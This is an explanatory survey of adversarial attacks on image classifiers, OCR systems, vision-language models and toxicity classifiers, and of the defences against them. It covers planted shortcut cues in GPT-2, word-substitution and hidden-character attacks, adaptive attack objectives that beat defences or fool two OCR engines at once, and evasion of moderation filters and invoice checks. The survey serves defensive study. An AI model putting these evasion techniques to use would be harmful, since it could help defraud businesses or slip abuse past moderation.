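| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to associate the visible shapes with their wrong labels, so it did worse than chance on real photographs. The images were still adversarial, so an attack can succeed without changing any cue that predicts the label.

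He also built a task with no fragile cues. Every image was almost all black or almost all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule based on overall brightness would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a network was trained to match 99.9% of the labels, changes of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data and became brittle as it memorised the wrong labels.

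This is a real case of the imagined network that uses the right cue but has faults elsewhere. It shows that brittleness alone does not prove that a network relies on cues people ignore. Engstrom and colleagues say they never claimed it did. They claim that fragile but useful features exist and cause part of the problem, so removing the faults would not be enough. They add that Nakkiran's images do not transfer, which supports the link between transfer and shared features.

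*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how often attacks exploit a fault in one network and how often they alter features that other networks also use. For each successful attack, the researchers ran the original and altered images through four copies of the network trained from different random starting points. If the copies' outputs hardly changed, the attack had probably exploited a fault in the original network. If they changed as much as they would between two real images of different classes, the attack had probably altered shared features. Very small perturbations often exploited faults, while larger ones mostly altered shared features.

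The faults were also easier to disrupt. When Crawford and colleagues applied the slight crops, rotations, flips and colour changes they had used in training, ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, but images made not to transfer returned to their original label 85.7% of the time. WASP's watermark lost most of its effect on Qwen when the researchers shrank the page, so it may partly exploit faults of this kind. Shrinking could equally have blurred fine patterns that other models also use, and the researchers didn't test which explanation was right.

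Ilyas and colleagues also made training images that were meant to contain only robust features, and ordinary training on them produced a fairly robust network. The effect seems limited. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with changes of up to 8/255, accuracy under attack was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on attacked images. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained fragile features.

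### What kind of cues these are

A feature can predict labels in one dataset but be of little use for anything else. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that fragile features helped networks that learned from labels but did poorly when transferred to other training methods, such as learning to fill in hidden parts of an image. They regard these features as shortcuts tied to one way of training. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile features are entangled with robust ones, so a pattern that looks like noise on its own may be related to a shape that people recognise.

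Two papers from 2025 trace the problem to how a network stores features. A network can represent more features than it has internal dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Each feature then interferes slightly with others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* explains that a network can learn to ignore this interference as long as few features are active at once.

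Suppose 100 features each add 0.01 to the score for "7" by accident. If an ordinary image contains only three of them, they add 0.03, so the network can safely ignore anything below 0.1. An attacker who weakly activates all 100 adds 1.0. The linear account uses the same arithmetic, with pixels instead of features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows in small artificial models and image classifiers that such overlaps between features are enough to make a network vulnerable. It does not show that every vulnerable network has them.

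These experiments used photographs, single digits and artificial data. Page-reading models learn by similar methods, so they probably also rely on fragile cues and have faults, but the experiments don't show how much each contributes to a misread invoice.

### Why text needs a partly different explanation

BERT-Attack left most of an average film review unchanged, so its effect can't come from thousands of invisible changes to the input. Replacing a word changes little for the reader, but it is a large change for the model because the model receives a different token. The linear calculation still helps the attacker choose among replacements, as in HotFlip.

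Misspellings and hidden characters often work by removing evidence the classifier would have used, so they can succeed even when it doesn't rely on a fragile cue. They do the most damage when the classifier relies heavily on the altered words and little on the rest of the sentence.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, studied this by planting a false cue. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted an actor's name in about 0.3% of the training reviews, using one name only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then changed only the names in test reviews.

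| Test reviews | Original name | Name from positive reviews | Name from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% correct | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% correct | 33.4% | 87.4% |

A reader would ignore the name and judge the film by what the reviewer says about it. The model had learned from about 75 of nearly 25,000 reviews to use the name as a cue. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, it misclassified every test review with the misleading name. Even a name that matched the label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points when names were planted in 0.1% of the reviews.

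The researchers traced the effect to a few attention heads, components that pass information between tokens. The model's first layers retrieved information about the name. Some heads in later layers then gave the name a lot of weight and pushed the output towards one label, without first using the evidence in the rest of the review. Copying this pathway's activity from a review with the misleading name into one with a neutral name reproduced over half of the fall in accuracy. Switching off the heads greatly reduced the name's effect and did little other harm.

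This is strong evidence about the mechanism, because Eshuijs and colleagues knew which cue they had planted. It doesn't show how often real training data contain such cues or whether much larger current models handle them the same way. Perspective's high scores for negated insults suggest that Perspective had learned to rely on a similar cue from real moderation data.

### Switching off a head in a toxicity classifier

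If a few attention heads cause a classifier's mistakes, switching them off might make it more robust to attacks. Furniturewala and Zubiaga tried this in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025, revised 2026) on toxicity classifiers built on the language models BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019). They used two datasets, one from Jigsaw of comments by Wikipedia users and another, ToxiGen, of statements about minority groups generated by the language model GPT-3.

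Researchers used a white-box attack that replaces words, though, as with other attacks of this kind, the replacements may change the text's meaning. They then switched off each attention head in turn and measured the classifier's accuracy on the altered texts. Switching off a single head in RoBERTa raised accuracy on the altered Jigsaw comments by 70.4 percentage points.

To check that the result wasn't due to chance, the researchers chose the head using half of the altered texts and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the second half rose from almost zero to 71.6% for RoBERTa and 50.9% for BERT. The improvement therefore extends to texts that weren't used to choose the head, but its size depends on two features of the test.

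First, the researchers ranked the heads only on altered texts that had already fooled the classifier, so accuracy started close to zero. With only two labels, any change to the classifier's answer on these texts counted as a correction. Even a harmful change to the classifier could hardly lower the score, because the test left out texts on which the attack had failed, where switching off a head could introduce new errors.

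The other is the mix of toxic and harmless texts. The Jigsaw test had 583 toxic texts and 6,817 harmless ones, and the attack on BERT succeeded 5,026 times. At most 583 of those successes could have been on toxic texts, so at least 4,443, or 88%, were harmless texts that the classifier now flagged as toxic. In one of the paper's examples, changing "USA" to "us" in a complaint about the immigration system caused such a false alarm. Most of these attacks therefore would not help someone post abuse, which requires getting a toxic text classified as harmless.

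A classifier that labelled every text harmless would classify at least 88% of these altered texts correctly without detecting any abuse. Switching off BERT's best head gave 50.9% accuracy, and switching off five heads gave 84.7%. If the head detects toxicity, removing it would make the classifier label more texts harmless, which would raise accuracy on this test even if the classifier were no better at resisting attacks.

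Furniturewala and Zubiaga ran a test that can check this. They switched off the two most vulnerable heads in each model and varied the share of toxic texts in the Jigsaw test. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Toxic share | BERT, gain on altered texts | BERT, loss on unaltered texts | RoBERTa, gain on altered texts | RoBERTa, loss on unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.5 | 0.9 | 87.1 | 1.7 |
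| 50% | 36.4 | 9.6 | 48.6 | 19.5 |
| 90% | 7.3 | 18.6 | 9.9 | 36.9 |

As the share of toxic texts rises, the gain nearly disappears and performance on unaltered texts drops further. The researchers conclude that on this dataset the heads act almost entirely as toxicity detectors.

Accuracy on a mixed set is the weighted average of accuracy on its toxic and harmless texts, so the gain should change in a straight line with the share of toxic texts, and it very nearly does. Extending the line to a set with only toxic texts gives a gain of about zero for both models, which means that switching off the heads recovered almost none of the abuse that the attack had disguised. The same calculation for unaltered texts suggests that BERT would miss about 21 more of every 100 toxic comments, and RoBERTa about 41 more. A site that adopted this repair would have fewer false alarms but would let through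 more undisguised abuse.

The ToxiGen results are more encouraging, because switching off the heads did recover some disguised toxic statements. As the toxic share rose from 10% to 90%, BERT's gain fell only from 31.7 to 15.5 points, while RoBERTa's rose from 27.3 to 38.4. Accuracy on unaltered texts never fell by more than 2.4 points. But these gains also come from texts chosen because the attack had worked, so they don't show how much more abuse the repaired classifier would catch among all the texts an attacker might send.

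## Defences, and how they are tested

A defence can clean the input, change how the model learns, combine several answers or check the output. A fair test of any of these needs an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. For example, running OCR on rendered text stopped most of the hidden-character attacks that Boucher and colleagues had already made, but it did not stop the accents they later chose to mislead the OCR.

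### Cleaning the page image

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from smooth shading to fine checks. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the fine ones. If a perturbation gives a fine pattern a strength of 3, rounding to the nearest multiple of 10 removes it. But an attacker who knows about the compression can raise the strength to 6, which rounds up to 10, so the perturbation survives and becomes stronger. Heavy compression also harms ordinary pages, because the sharp edges of letters depend on the same fine patterns.

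Converting the page to black and white removes faint changes more thoroughly, though it doesn't stop attacks like SCAR that flip whole pixels. Small changes can also still flip pixels near the threshold between black and white. If the threshold is 128, darkening a grey pixel at the edge of a letter from 130 to 126 turns it from white to black. The conversion can also erase pencil notes and pale stamps, which may matter on a form.

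Resizing disturbs a perturbation that the attacker has fitted to an exact grid of pixels. But if the system always uses the same size, the attacker can include that step in the calculation. Song and Shmatikov point out that many systems use standard preprocessing, which makes it easy to reconstruct. A random size is harder to plan for, so the attacker looks for an image x′ that causes a large loss on average:

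maximise over x′: average over sizes s of L(f(resize(x′, s)), y)

Han and colleagues optimised their watermark for several sizes, which roughly doubled its success rate against Qwen on shrunken pages. Testing only the original watermark would have missed about half of the risk that remained after shrinking.

### Why hiding the gradient can look like a strong defence

Rounding each pixel to black or white removes some perturbations, but it also interferes with the calculation used to find them. A white-box attack calculates how the loss would change if a pixel became very slightly darker. Pixels at 235 and 234 both become white, so the calculated effect is zero for nearly every pixel. The calculation therefore doesn't show which pixels to change, and the attack fails even if flipping a single pixel would have caused an error.

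In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of those completely and the other partly.

An attacker can get past a rounding step by using the real step to compute the model's answer and a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient. If the step rounds each pixel to black or white, the approximation might be a gradual slope between the two. The attacker can then see from the gradient that darkening a pixel would help, even though the first small change has no visible effect. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

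A defence may only be hiding the gradient if a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. The same is true if an attack ever fails when there is no limit on the changes, since the attacker could replace the whole page.

Text attacks that rely on a classifier's scores can fail when a defence makes those scores vary randomly. If the score varies by about 0.05 between readings of the same text, TextFooler may overlook a word whose real effect is 0.03. Averaging 100 readings would reduce the noise to about 0.005, so the defence may only have increased the number of readings the attack needs.

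### Normalising text

Unicode normalisation answers attacks that change only the stored characters. Write N for the program that normalises a string. If

N(x′) = N(x), then f(N(x′)) = f(N(x))

for any classifier f that always gives the same answer to the same string. An adaptive attacker gains nothing from a change that N removes, and has to find one that it leaves in.

NFC, one of several standard forms that Unicode defines, merges equivalent encodings, such as the two for "ö". NFKC goes further and replaces variants such as full-width letters with ordinary ones. It also turns "10²" into "102", which would be a serious error in an engineering report. A moderation site can limit such damage by normalising only the copy it gives the classifier and publishing the original.

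Unicode normalisation does not turn a Cyrillic а into a Latin a, because Unicode treats them as different letters. A program can convert one to the other with a separate table of look-alikes, but applying the table everywhere would damage genuine Russian text. Normalisation also leaves misspellings and synonyms unchanged, because they consist of ordinary characters. Spelling correction can repair some misspellings, but it risks false alarms.

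### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training shows the model altered inputs with their correct labels. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over x′ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y)]

Here θ is the model's parameters, and S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the trainer considers. The inner part finds the version with the highest loss, as an attacker would. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. If three versions of a comment have losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.6, training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the third.

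Adversarial training requires extra computation, because every training step includes an attack. It can also reduce accuracy on ordinary input. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Madry and colleagues' network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly after adversarial training, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

In adversarial training on text, the trainer usually can't find the version of a sentence that maximizes the model's loss. If each word in a 20-word sentence can be kept or replaced with one of four synonyms, the sentence has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. Training therefore relies on an attack that searches a small part of them, and the model may learn to resist that attack while remaining vulnerable to a better one.

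The choice of S(x) matters just as much. If it contains only misspellings, the objective does not reward resistance to synonyms. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) give some evidence of this problem in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*. They tested BERT detectors on PHEME, a set of tweets that journalists had labelled as rumours or non-rumours.

Training BERT to give synonyms similar embeddings lowered the success rate of a synonym attack from 58.3% to 43.8%, and also helped against misspellings. But the success rate of an attack that rephrased parts of the text rose slightly, from 43.6% to 47.3%. Adversarial training with small changes to the embeddings did not lower the success rate of any of the four attacks tested by even three percentage points. A likely reason is that replacing a real word can move its embedding further than the small changes used in training.

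### Voting on masked copies

Except for normalisation, the defences described so far might still fail against a better attack. Certified robustness means proving that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer on a given input. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RanMASK, which provides this guarantee for text at a chosen level of statistical confidence.

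RanMASK makes many copies of a text and hides a different random selection of words in each. A classifier trained on masked texts labels every copy, and RanMASK returns the most common label. An altered word can affect only the copies in which it is visible.

Suppose a text has 100 words and each copy shows 30. If an attacker changes one word, the change appears in 30% of the copies. In the worst case, the votes from all of those copies change. A label that started with over 80% of the votes still keeps more than half.

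For d changed words in a text of h words, with k visible, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With two changed words in the example, Δ is about 0.51. Even a unanimous vote could fall to 49%, so no certificate is possible.

Zeng and colleagues use a tighter condition. Write p for the leading label's share of the vote on the original text. Their certificate requires

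p − β · Δ > 0.5

where β is the leading label's share among copies of the original that show at least one of the positions the attacker will change. If those copies were already giving some votes to other labels, the attacker can take fewer votes from the leader.

The two-word case still fails even with the exact value of β. Subtracting β · Δ removes all the leading label's votes from copies that show either position, which leaves only its votes from copies that hide both, and those copies are only 49% of the total.

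The program can't try every possible mask on a long text, so it estimates p from a sample. If the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 masked copies "toxic", the true share is at least about 87%, with 99.9% confidence. This is above the 80% threshold in the example, so the program can certify the text against one changed word.

### What the masking certificates cover

Zeng and colleagues report that they could certify more than half of the texts against any change of five words on AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, the figure was two words. *MaskPure* (2024), which compares RanMASK with a related method, gives these figures for AG News:

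| Words masked | RanMASK accuracy | Median certified changes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 word |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 words |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 words |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 words |

Masking more words allows a certificate to cover more changed words, but leaves the classifier with less to read. In a 40-word news item with 90% masked, only four words are visible in each copy. If an attacker changes five words, all five are hidden in about 57% of copies, so a certificate is possible if the classifier labels nearly all the masked copies correctly.

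The upper rows are harder to reconcile with the formula. With 40% of words masked, a single changed word is hidden in only 40% of copies, too few to guarantee a majority. The result for 70% masking has the same problem, as the 100-word example shows. These figures may depend on how the researchers estimated β, and are weaker evidence than the result at 90%.

Chai and colleagues object that methods of this kind treat every word as equally likely to change, whereas attackers pick the influential ones. The simple limit of 0.3 still holds, whichever word the attacker picks. The objection would matter if someone estimated β from randomly chosen words, because the attacker's choice could leave the leading label with fewer safe votes.

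The certificate also covers changes that reverse the meaning. If RanMASK certifies a review against one changed word, the classifier must give the same answer when "good" becomes "bad". This matters less for news topics, where changing a few words rarely turns a sports report into a business one. For sentiment, a certificate that covers many changed words may mean that the classifier's answer stays the same when it should change.

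RanMASK counts a misspelling as one changed word, so it can certify against "idiiot" without a dictionary. But its proof compares texts of the same length, position by position. Adding a word at the start shifts every later word, and removing all the spaces leaves a single word, so the proof does not apply to either change as it does to a substitution.

Masking can reduce accuracy on longer texts. *CERT-ED* (2024) found that with 95% of words masked, RanMASK's accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Masking fewer words removes much of the protection. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), RanMASK classified 93.5% of unaltered AG News texts correctly with 30% of words masked, but three attacks succeeded on 54% to 76% of texts.

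### Proofs for insertions, deletions and reordering

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended certification to synonym replacement and to the reordering, insertion and deletion of words. Like RanMASK, it classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a vote. It alters the words' embeddings and positions, using a different kind of randomness for each type of edit.

For synonym substitution, the defence chooses close replacements more often than distant ones. For reordering, it shuffles words within groups. For insertion, it shuffles the text and adds random noise to the embeddings, and for deletion, it shuffles the text and randomly removes words.

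Each kind of edit also has its own measure of size. For reordering, the measure is the total distance that all the words move. The certified limit is

λ · (p_A − p_B)

where λ sets how far words may move during the random shuffling, and p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the two leading labels. If λ is 50 and the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the limit is 40. Swapping two neighbouring words uses up 2 of that, while swapping two words 20 places apart uses up all 40. For deletion, the measure is simply the number of missing words. For insertion, it includes distance in the embedding space, so the limit doesn't translate into a fixed number of words.

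The table shows BERT's results at the lowest level of randomness. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof of robustness.

| Texts | Ordinary BERT, no attack | Certified, synonyms | Certified, reordering | Certified, insertion | Certified, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 94.4% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
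| IMDB reviews | 91.5% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 90.2% across the two model designs they tested, compared with 91.2% for ordinary models without an attack. The average uses the best of three levels of randomness for each combination. Each certified figure comes from 500 texts, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

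These percentages can't be compared directly with RanMASK's "over 50%", which is the share of texts certified against five arbitrary word changes. The definition in *Text-CRS* sets no minimum size for the edit, and certified accuracy falls as the required size increases, eventually to zero. Text-CRS covers more kinds of edit, but RanMASK can be used without knowing which synonyms or misspellings the attacker will choose.

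The researchers also tested Text-CRS on texts that five existing attacks had altered to fool ordinary models. Its average certified accuracy was 81.7%, which they call a 64% improvement on earlier methods. One of those methods, SAFER, can certify only synonym substitutions, so the comparison scores it zero on the four attacks that make other changes. SAFER still classified many of those texts correctly, though without a proof. Counting its correct answers gives an average of about 76%, so the practical gap on these texts was closer to 6 points.

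Certification is slow because the model must classify many altered copies of each text. Zhang and colleagues used 100,000 copies to certify each ordinary test text, which would take 100 seconds at 1,000 classifications a second. A site could use fewer copies for routine decisions, but its estimates would be less certain and its certificates would cover a smaller range of changes.

RanMASK and Text-CRS were built around models that are now old, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to current language models. A later method, *CERT-ED*, extends the approach by randomly deleting parts of the text instead of masking them, and certifies against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. It gave better certificates and higher accuracy than RanMASK on four of five datasets. On the short texts of AG News, RanMASK did better at the highest levels of masking, probably because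 masks preserve the positions of the remaining words. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank texts, such as those in search engines.

### Averaging over paraphrases and detectors

In December 2025, Chai and colleagues proposed a framework for detecting harmful posts that doesn't depend on recognising a particular kind of edit. The language model Llama rewrites each post several times in ways meant to keep its meaning. A detector then scores the original and all the paraphrases, and the system averages the scores.

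Suppose an attacker has lowered an abusive post's score to 0.1, but nine paraphrases of it each score 0.8. The average of the ten scores is 0.73, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 still flags the post. Averaging works here because the paraphrases replace the wording the attacker chose to fool the detector.

Chai and colleagues derive a lower limit on the probability of a correct answer:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / [(N + 1) · δ²]

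N is the number of paraphrases, σ² is the variance of a single score, and δ is the distance between the expected score and the threshold. With σ² = 0.09, δ = 0.2 and nine paraphrases, the limit is 77.5%. With 19 paraphrases, it rises to about 89%.

This does not guarantee protection against attack. The formula assumes that the original and its paraphrases have the same expected score, but the attacker has deliberately chosen an original with a low score. It also assumes that the errors are largely unrelated. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average never falls below 0.045, however many paraphrases the system adds, and the limit in this example never rises above zero.

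The full system, ARHOCD, uses five detectors built on BERT and similar language models. With nine paraphrases plus the original, it would produce 50 scores for each post. A small network sets the weight of each score. It starts from a rule that gives less weight to a text when the detectors' scores for it differ, and to a detector when its scores vary widely between paraphrases. But a detector can be consistently wrong, for example by giving every paraphrase of an abusive post a score of 0.1, so the network also learns from labelled examples. The researchers alternate between training the detectors and training the weighting network, using separate sets of ordinary and attacked posts.

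They first tested simpler versions that averaged the scores without ARHOCD's learned weights. The table shows how often four attacks succeeded on PHEME.

| Detector | Misspellings | Synonyms | Rephrasing | Several kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| BERT with adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| BERT after a language model repairs the text | 19.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
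| BERT, averaged over paraphrases | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Five detectors, averaged over paraphrases | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

Paraphrasing helped a lot. Having a language model repair the text once helped nearly as much, and worked better against rephrasing attacks. Adding more detectors helped further, especially against the attack that combined several kinds of change.

The researchers then trained ARHOCD on examples of the first three attacks and kept the fourth for testing. The attacks it had trained on succeeded 10.6% of the time, and the new one succeeded 13.2% of the time. The new attack succeeded 15.4% of the time against the best competing method. The researchers had given the competing methods comparable steps for generating texts and combining detectors, so most of the improvement over plain BERT seems to come from those steps rather than from ARHOCD's way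 of weighting the scores.

A version of ARHOCD that used only BERT was much less robust to the new attack than to the three it had trained on. The new attack succeeded 30.7% of the time, compared with an average of 14.9% for the other three. Some of this gap reflects the strength of the new attack, which was also the most successful against ordinary BERT. But its success rate was only about 1.4 times the average of the other three against ordinary BERT, and twice their average against the trained version. This suggests the training protected less well against a kind of attack it hadn't included.

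Chai and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the detector's details. Yet all four attacks they tested predate the framework, and none was designed to exploit its paraphrasing step. In a stricter test, the attacker would search for wording that keeps the average score low across many paraphrases. The attacker might also benefit if Llama softened an insult while rewriting it. The system resisted existing attacks well, including one left out of training, but the results don't establish how well it would resist a fully adaptive attack.

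ARHOCD's reported accuracy on the PHEME posts after the new attack was 82.9%, and the attack's success rate was 13.2%. Under the researchers' definitions, these figures imply that ARHOCD classified about 95% of the posts correctly before the attack. They don't show how many extra false alarms paraphrasing would cause among ordinary posts on a real site.

### Comparing two readings of a page

An office can also run two different OCR engines and accept a page automatically only if they agree. This catches attacks that make one engine return a chosen false word but affect the other differently. It requires no change to either engine, but roughly doubles the work of reading.

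In Chen and Xu's 2020 tests, which altered the edges of letters, Tesseract and the attacked recogniser could have agreed on the attacker's chosen false reading in at most 19.6% of sentences. But Tesseract made some error in 83.5% of them, so most of the attacked pages would have gone to a clerk, and an attacker who wanted only to cause delays could still succeed.

Ordinary pages would cause disagreements too. A plain watermark made Tesseract misread 17.1% of the sentences. If errors occurred independently at that rate, and the other engine made none, a page with 20 watermarked sentences would have about a 98% chance of at least one disagreement. Comparing only the amount, date and account number would send far fewer pages for review but leave the rest unchecked.

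An adaptive attacker can include both engines in the objective:

minimise over x′: L₁(f₁(x′), t) + L₂(f₂(x′), t) + c · ‖x′ − x‖²

The first two terms push both engines towards the same false text t, and the third keeps the changes small. Balkanski and colleagues' attack on cheques got past a similar check, which compared the amount in figures with the amount in words, 17.1% of the time.

Agreement between two systems gives less protection when they share a weakness, as the two versions of LLaVA did in Han and colleagues' transfer tests. Products with different names may use the same underlying model, so an office that wants an independent second reading has to find out which model each one uses.

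## What the failures mean for document processing and content moderation

The harm from a successful attack depends on who can submit the input, what happens to the output, and whether a person looks at both. It also depends on whether anyone uses these attacks outside research. There is much better evidence of such use in email and social media than in documents.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

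Most of the attacks on page-reading models targeted copies that the researchers ran themselves. Sun and colleagues, for example, used the public weights of DeepSeek-OCR. An attack on such a copy takes only computing time, while an online OCR service may charge for each page, respond slowly and limit queries. Laboratory tests can show that a model has a weakness, but not that an outsider could exploit it through a company's upload page.

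Tests on live services are stronger evidence because the altered input has to survive whatever processing the company applies. Researchers have caused errors in Baidu's OCR engine, Google Translate, two search engines and Perspective. The cheque-reading software that Balkanski and colleagues attacked is an intermediate case because it was a commercial product that they ran themselves.

None of these tests shows that people with something to gain use the attacks. For email, there is such evidence going back more than 20 years, from the early spammers' tricks to the phishing links of 2018.

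PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online* describes an EU report on the largest online platforms. It mentions safety measures including software that detects emojis used as code for illegal activities, such as selling drugs. Platforms probably wouldn't look for these codes if nobody used them, but this doesn't show how often the codes work. They are also a borderline kind of adversarial input, because only readers who know the code understand the message.

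The evidence on documents is limited. In the experiments on cheques, invoices and a driving licence, the researchers altered the documents themselves, so the results are not evidence of real fraud. The experiments also did not test a live identity check or a licence-plate reader.

An attack on a bank's cheque-reading software could go unnoticed. The altered cheque would still look normal, and the bank might record the misread amount as an ordinary OCR error, so a lack of reported cases would not show that nobody has tried. To find out how often this happens, banks would have to keep the original image files and examine them for deliberate changes whenever they found a misreading.

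### Who can alter a document, and who looks at it

An accounts department is exposed to these attacks because suppliers control every pixel of the files they send it. Someone who breaks into a mailbox could also alter a genuine supplier's invoice before the customer receives it.

Printing a false total requires no knowledge of the model, but an adversarial invoice has two advantages for a dishonest supplier. A clerk who opens the page to approve the payment sees the correct total, and if the customer later complains, the supplier can point out that the invoice was right. The attack mainly suits invoices sent as files rather than on paper.

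The people who rely on the extracted text may never see the page. In Song and Shmatikov's email example, the altered date could mislead an investigator who searched the OCR output years later, though not the person who had received the original. Sun and colleagues point out that OCR output also goes into databases, search systems and AI agents, so a wrong transcription can affect financial or legal decisions.

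A clerk can catch a misreading only if the screen shows the page next to the extracted fields. Comparing every field would take much of the time the software saves, so an office might check only invoices above a certain amount. It should take that amount from a source other than the extracted total, because an attacker could make the software read a large total as a small one and avoid the check.

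### One invoice, with and without a check

Suppose a furniture company sends an invoice for four boxes of paper at €25 each, two chairs at €300 each and one desk at €300. The three lines come to €100, €600 and €300, so the net amount is €1,000. Tax at 20% adds €200, which makes the total €1,200.

Without any check, the customer's software pays whatever total it extracts. A check could multiply each quantity by its price, add up the lines, add the tax and compare the result with the extracted total. The table shows what happens if an attack makes the software misread different fields.

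| What the software misreads | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Total, as €12,000 | Pays €10,800 too much | Stops, because 1,000 + 200 is not 12,000 |
| Chair line, as €900 | Pays the right amount but records the wrong cost | Stops, because 2 × 300 is not 900 |
| Chair price, as €800, with four other figures changed to match | Pays €1,200 too much | Pays €1,200 too much |
| Supplier's bank account | Pays the wrong account | Pays the wrong account |
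| Due date | May pay late | May pay late |
| Invoice number | May miss a duplicate | May miss a duplicate |

The check catches a change to a single amount but not a consistent set of changes. In the third row, the attack has to change the price and also make the software read the chair line as €1,600, the net amount as €2,000, the tax as €400 and the total as €2,400. This is probably much harder than changing one number, since Pintore and colleagues had less success when they tried to control several answers about the same invoice. It may still be possible, because Balkanski and colleagues got both readings of some cheques to show the same false amount.

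The bank account number may be the most valuable field to a thief, and checking the invoice's arithmetic doesn't protect it. The customer can compare the extracted account number with the one it stored when it first approved the supplier. Comparing the invoice with the original order would also reveal that the chairs should cost €300 each. These comparisons work even if the OCR program is easy to fool, because the sender of the invoice can't change the customer's own records. They don't help with a new supplier or an unexpected bill, so a person should read those pages.

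The check can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary misreading or a supplier's addition error. That doesn't matter for the payment, since a clerk needs to look at all three. But the office should keep the original file in case somebody wants to investigate the cause.

### How filters and moderators divide the work

Yang and colleagues describe how platforms commonly screen posts with an automatic filter and may pass uncertain cases to people. Platforms have no record, such as an order or stored account number, to check a comment against.

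Suppose a site removes comments that score above 0.9, sends those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a moderator, and publishes the rest. It automatically removes an insult that scores 0.95. If a misspelling lowers the score to 0.7, a moderator reads the insult and will probably recognise it. If the writer removes the spaces and adds a friendly word, the score might fall to 0.3, and the site publishes the comment without anyone checking it.

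Human review therefore helps when an attack leaves a comment's score near the filter's threshold, but not when it gives an abusive comment a low score. The site depends on readers to report those low-scoring comments after they appear. It could also send moderators a random sample of them, which would catch few insults but would show whether a new way of disguising them was getting past the filter.

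Large platforms leave most removals to software. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. The removal figures don't show how many of the posts that stayed up had been seen by a person.

### Harmless posts removed by mistake

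A site that tries to catch more disguised abuse may also flag more harmless comments. Suppose it receives 100,000 comments a day, of which 1,000 are abusive. A new spelling filter catches 100 more abusive comments but also flags 297 (0.3%) of the 99,000 harmless ones, or about three for every additional abusive comment. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on whether the site deletes flagged comments or sends them to a moderator.

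Attacks can also cause wrongful removals. Most of the successful word substitutions in Furniturewala and Zubiaga's test on Wikipedia comments made a classifier flag harmless text as toxic. An attacker usually can't edit someone else's post, but could write a slogan with hidden characters and encourage people to copy it. If the site's filter blocked all text with such characters, it would remove these people's harmless posts.

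Strict spelling rules could be particularly unfair to people who write in a dialect or a second language, since their ordinary spelling may look like a deliberate attempt to evade the filter. The studies of misspelling attacks discussed earlier don't measure this effect. A site could measure it before adopting a filter by running the filter on harmless comments from these writers, since an average over all comments might hide a high error rate for a small group.

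TikTok removed 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, and software handled 93.8% of them. TikTok reported that it had confirmed 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in that period as correct, according to Social Media Today. If the remaining 2.4% were all wrong, TikTok mistakenly removed about 2.5 million of these items.

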